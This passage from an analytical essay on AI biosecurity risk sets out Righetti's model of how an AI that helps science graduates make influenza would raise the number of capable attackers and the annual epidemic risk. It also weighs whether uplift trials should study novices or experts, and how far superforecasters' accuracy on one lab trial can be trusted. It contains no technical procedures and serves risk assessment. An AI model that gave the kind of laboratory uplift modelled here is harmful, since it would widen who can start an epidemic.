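Righetti did a more detailed version of this calculation for attacks in which one to five people try to start an epidemic. He drew on case studies, interviews, comparisons with other kinds of events, and the institute's July 2025 survey. He divided the world's potential attackers into about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others with enough money to try.

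Righetti then imagined an AI that passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it would raise the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, from 1% to 11%. It would also help them write attack plans that expert judges considered satisfactory. He estimated that this would raise the number of people able to carry out the work from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. The risk rose sevenfold, less than the elevenfold rise in capable people, mainly because he assumed the newly capable people were less likely than PhDs to attempt an attack.

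Multiplying out his central figures shows that people with PhDs account for roughly 70% of the risk before the AI arrives, although they make up less than a thousandth of the potential actors. Afterwards they account for about a fifth, and science graduates for about 60%. Part of this change comes from his assumption that people without PhDs would become twice as likely to try once they knew that AI could help them. Without that assumption, the risk would rise between fourfold and fivefold.

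These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% before the AI and from 0.15% to about 13% after it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to his own. But they had read his draft and reasoning first, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Their uncertainty also grew with each judgement they had to add, from about a factor of ten for the number of actors to a factor of 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

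### Whether trials should study novices or experts

Most of the public trials in biology recruited novices or people with modest training. Supporters of this choice argue first that such people far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that there are more than 100 science graduates for every PhD in laboratory biology. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if it became widely available. If so, giving novices the ability would remove the main barrier to attacks.

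Novices also have more room to improve. Righetti cites a 2024 assessment that put their chance of success at 5% at most, and that of highly skilled individuals at 55% to 75%.

The case for studying experts starts with the absolute size of their gain. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect governments and similarly well-resourced groups to gain less in relative terms, because they can already do so much. But they point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a group also has specialists, private data and advanced equipment. The people behind past attacks were often trained, as in Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was an American biodefence scientist.

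Another reason to study experts is that they will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. A company that waits for a trial to show that the model helps novices may therefore learn of the danger only after experts have been using it for a year or more.

Trials with experts are harder to run, though. Righetti, who wrote the lessons from the 2025 trial that METR published, says that teams of experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in novel research, and that the work needs closer oversight because it could be misused. He still wants researchers to start piloting them now. Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing each expert with themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did with some of their novices, but they would need two equally difficult tasks.

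Both sides could agree on how much a model helps each group and still disagree about which group to study, as the example with 1,000 or 10,000 novices shows. They would need to know how many people of each type would try, which no trial measures. Righetti rates the public evidence on those numbers as weak, though he thinks security agencies may have better data.

Given that uncertainty, studying only one group seems unwise. People with a science degree but little laboratory experience deserve particular attention, because there are many of them and they may be able to recognise some bad advice. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. A trial that does so should report the difference in success rates as well as the ratio.

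### What accuracy on one trial is worth

The superforecasters' better predictions of the laboratory trial are some reason to trust their estimates of what novices can do, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes superforecasters as people with a record of accuracy over short time horizons. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes on short-term questions because they find out whether they were right, but no one has had that kind of practice with human-caused pandemics.

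The trial was also a single event. Parry and colleagues scored the forecasters on 12 questions about it, but the answers were related, so anyone who expected novices to struggle would have done well on many of them. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of an outbreak, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. Those 15 still disagreed widely about the risk, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

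Events in 2028 are unlikely to settle the forecasters' disagreement. If there is no outbreak that year, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% will both look right. The usual scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the penalties would be 0.000001 and 0.0001, on a scale where the worst score is 1.

Forecasters have recently both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most of those surveyed for the July 2025 study thought AI would take more than five years to reach a level on the virology test that it had already reached or was about to reach. In the later survey, most overestimated how much the same generation of models would help novices in a laboratory. Forecasters who responded to the first error only by expecting everything to happen sooner would have made the second error worse.

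Predictions about future trials are easier to check. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before researchers from SecureBio and RAND reported that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that had misled participants, so 7% may be too low. A repeat trial would test that figure and improve the estimate of *p* for novices, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about *N*, the number of people who would attempt an attack.
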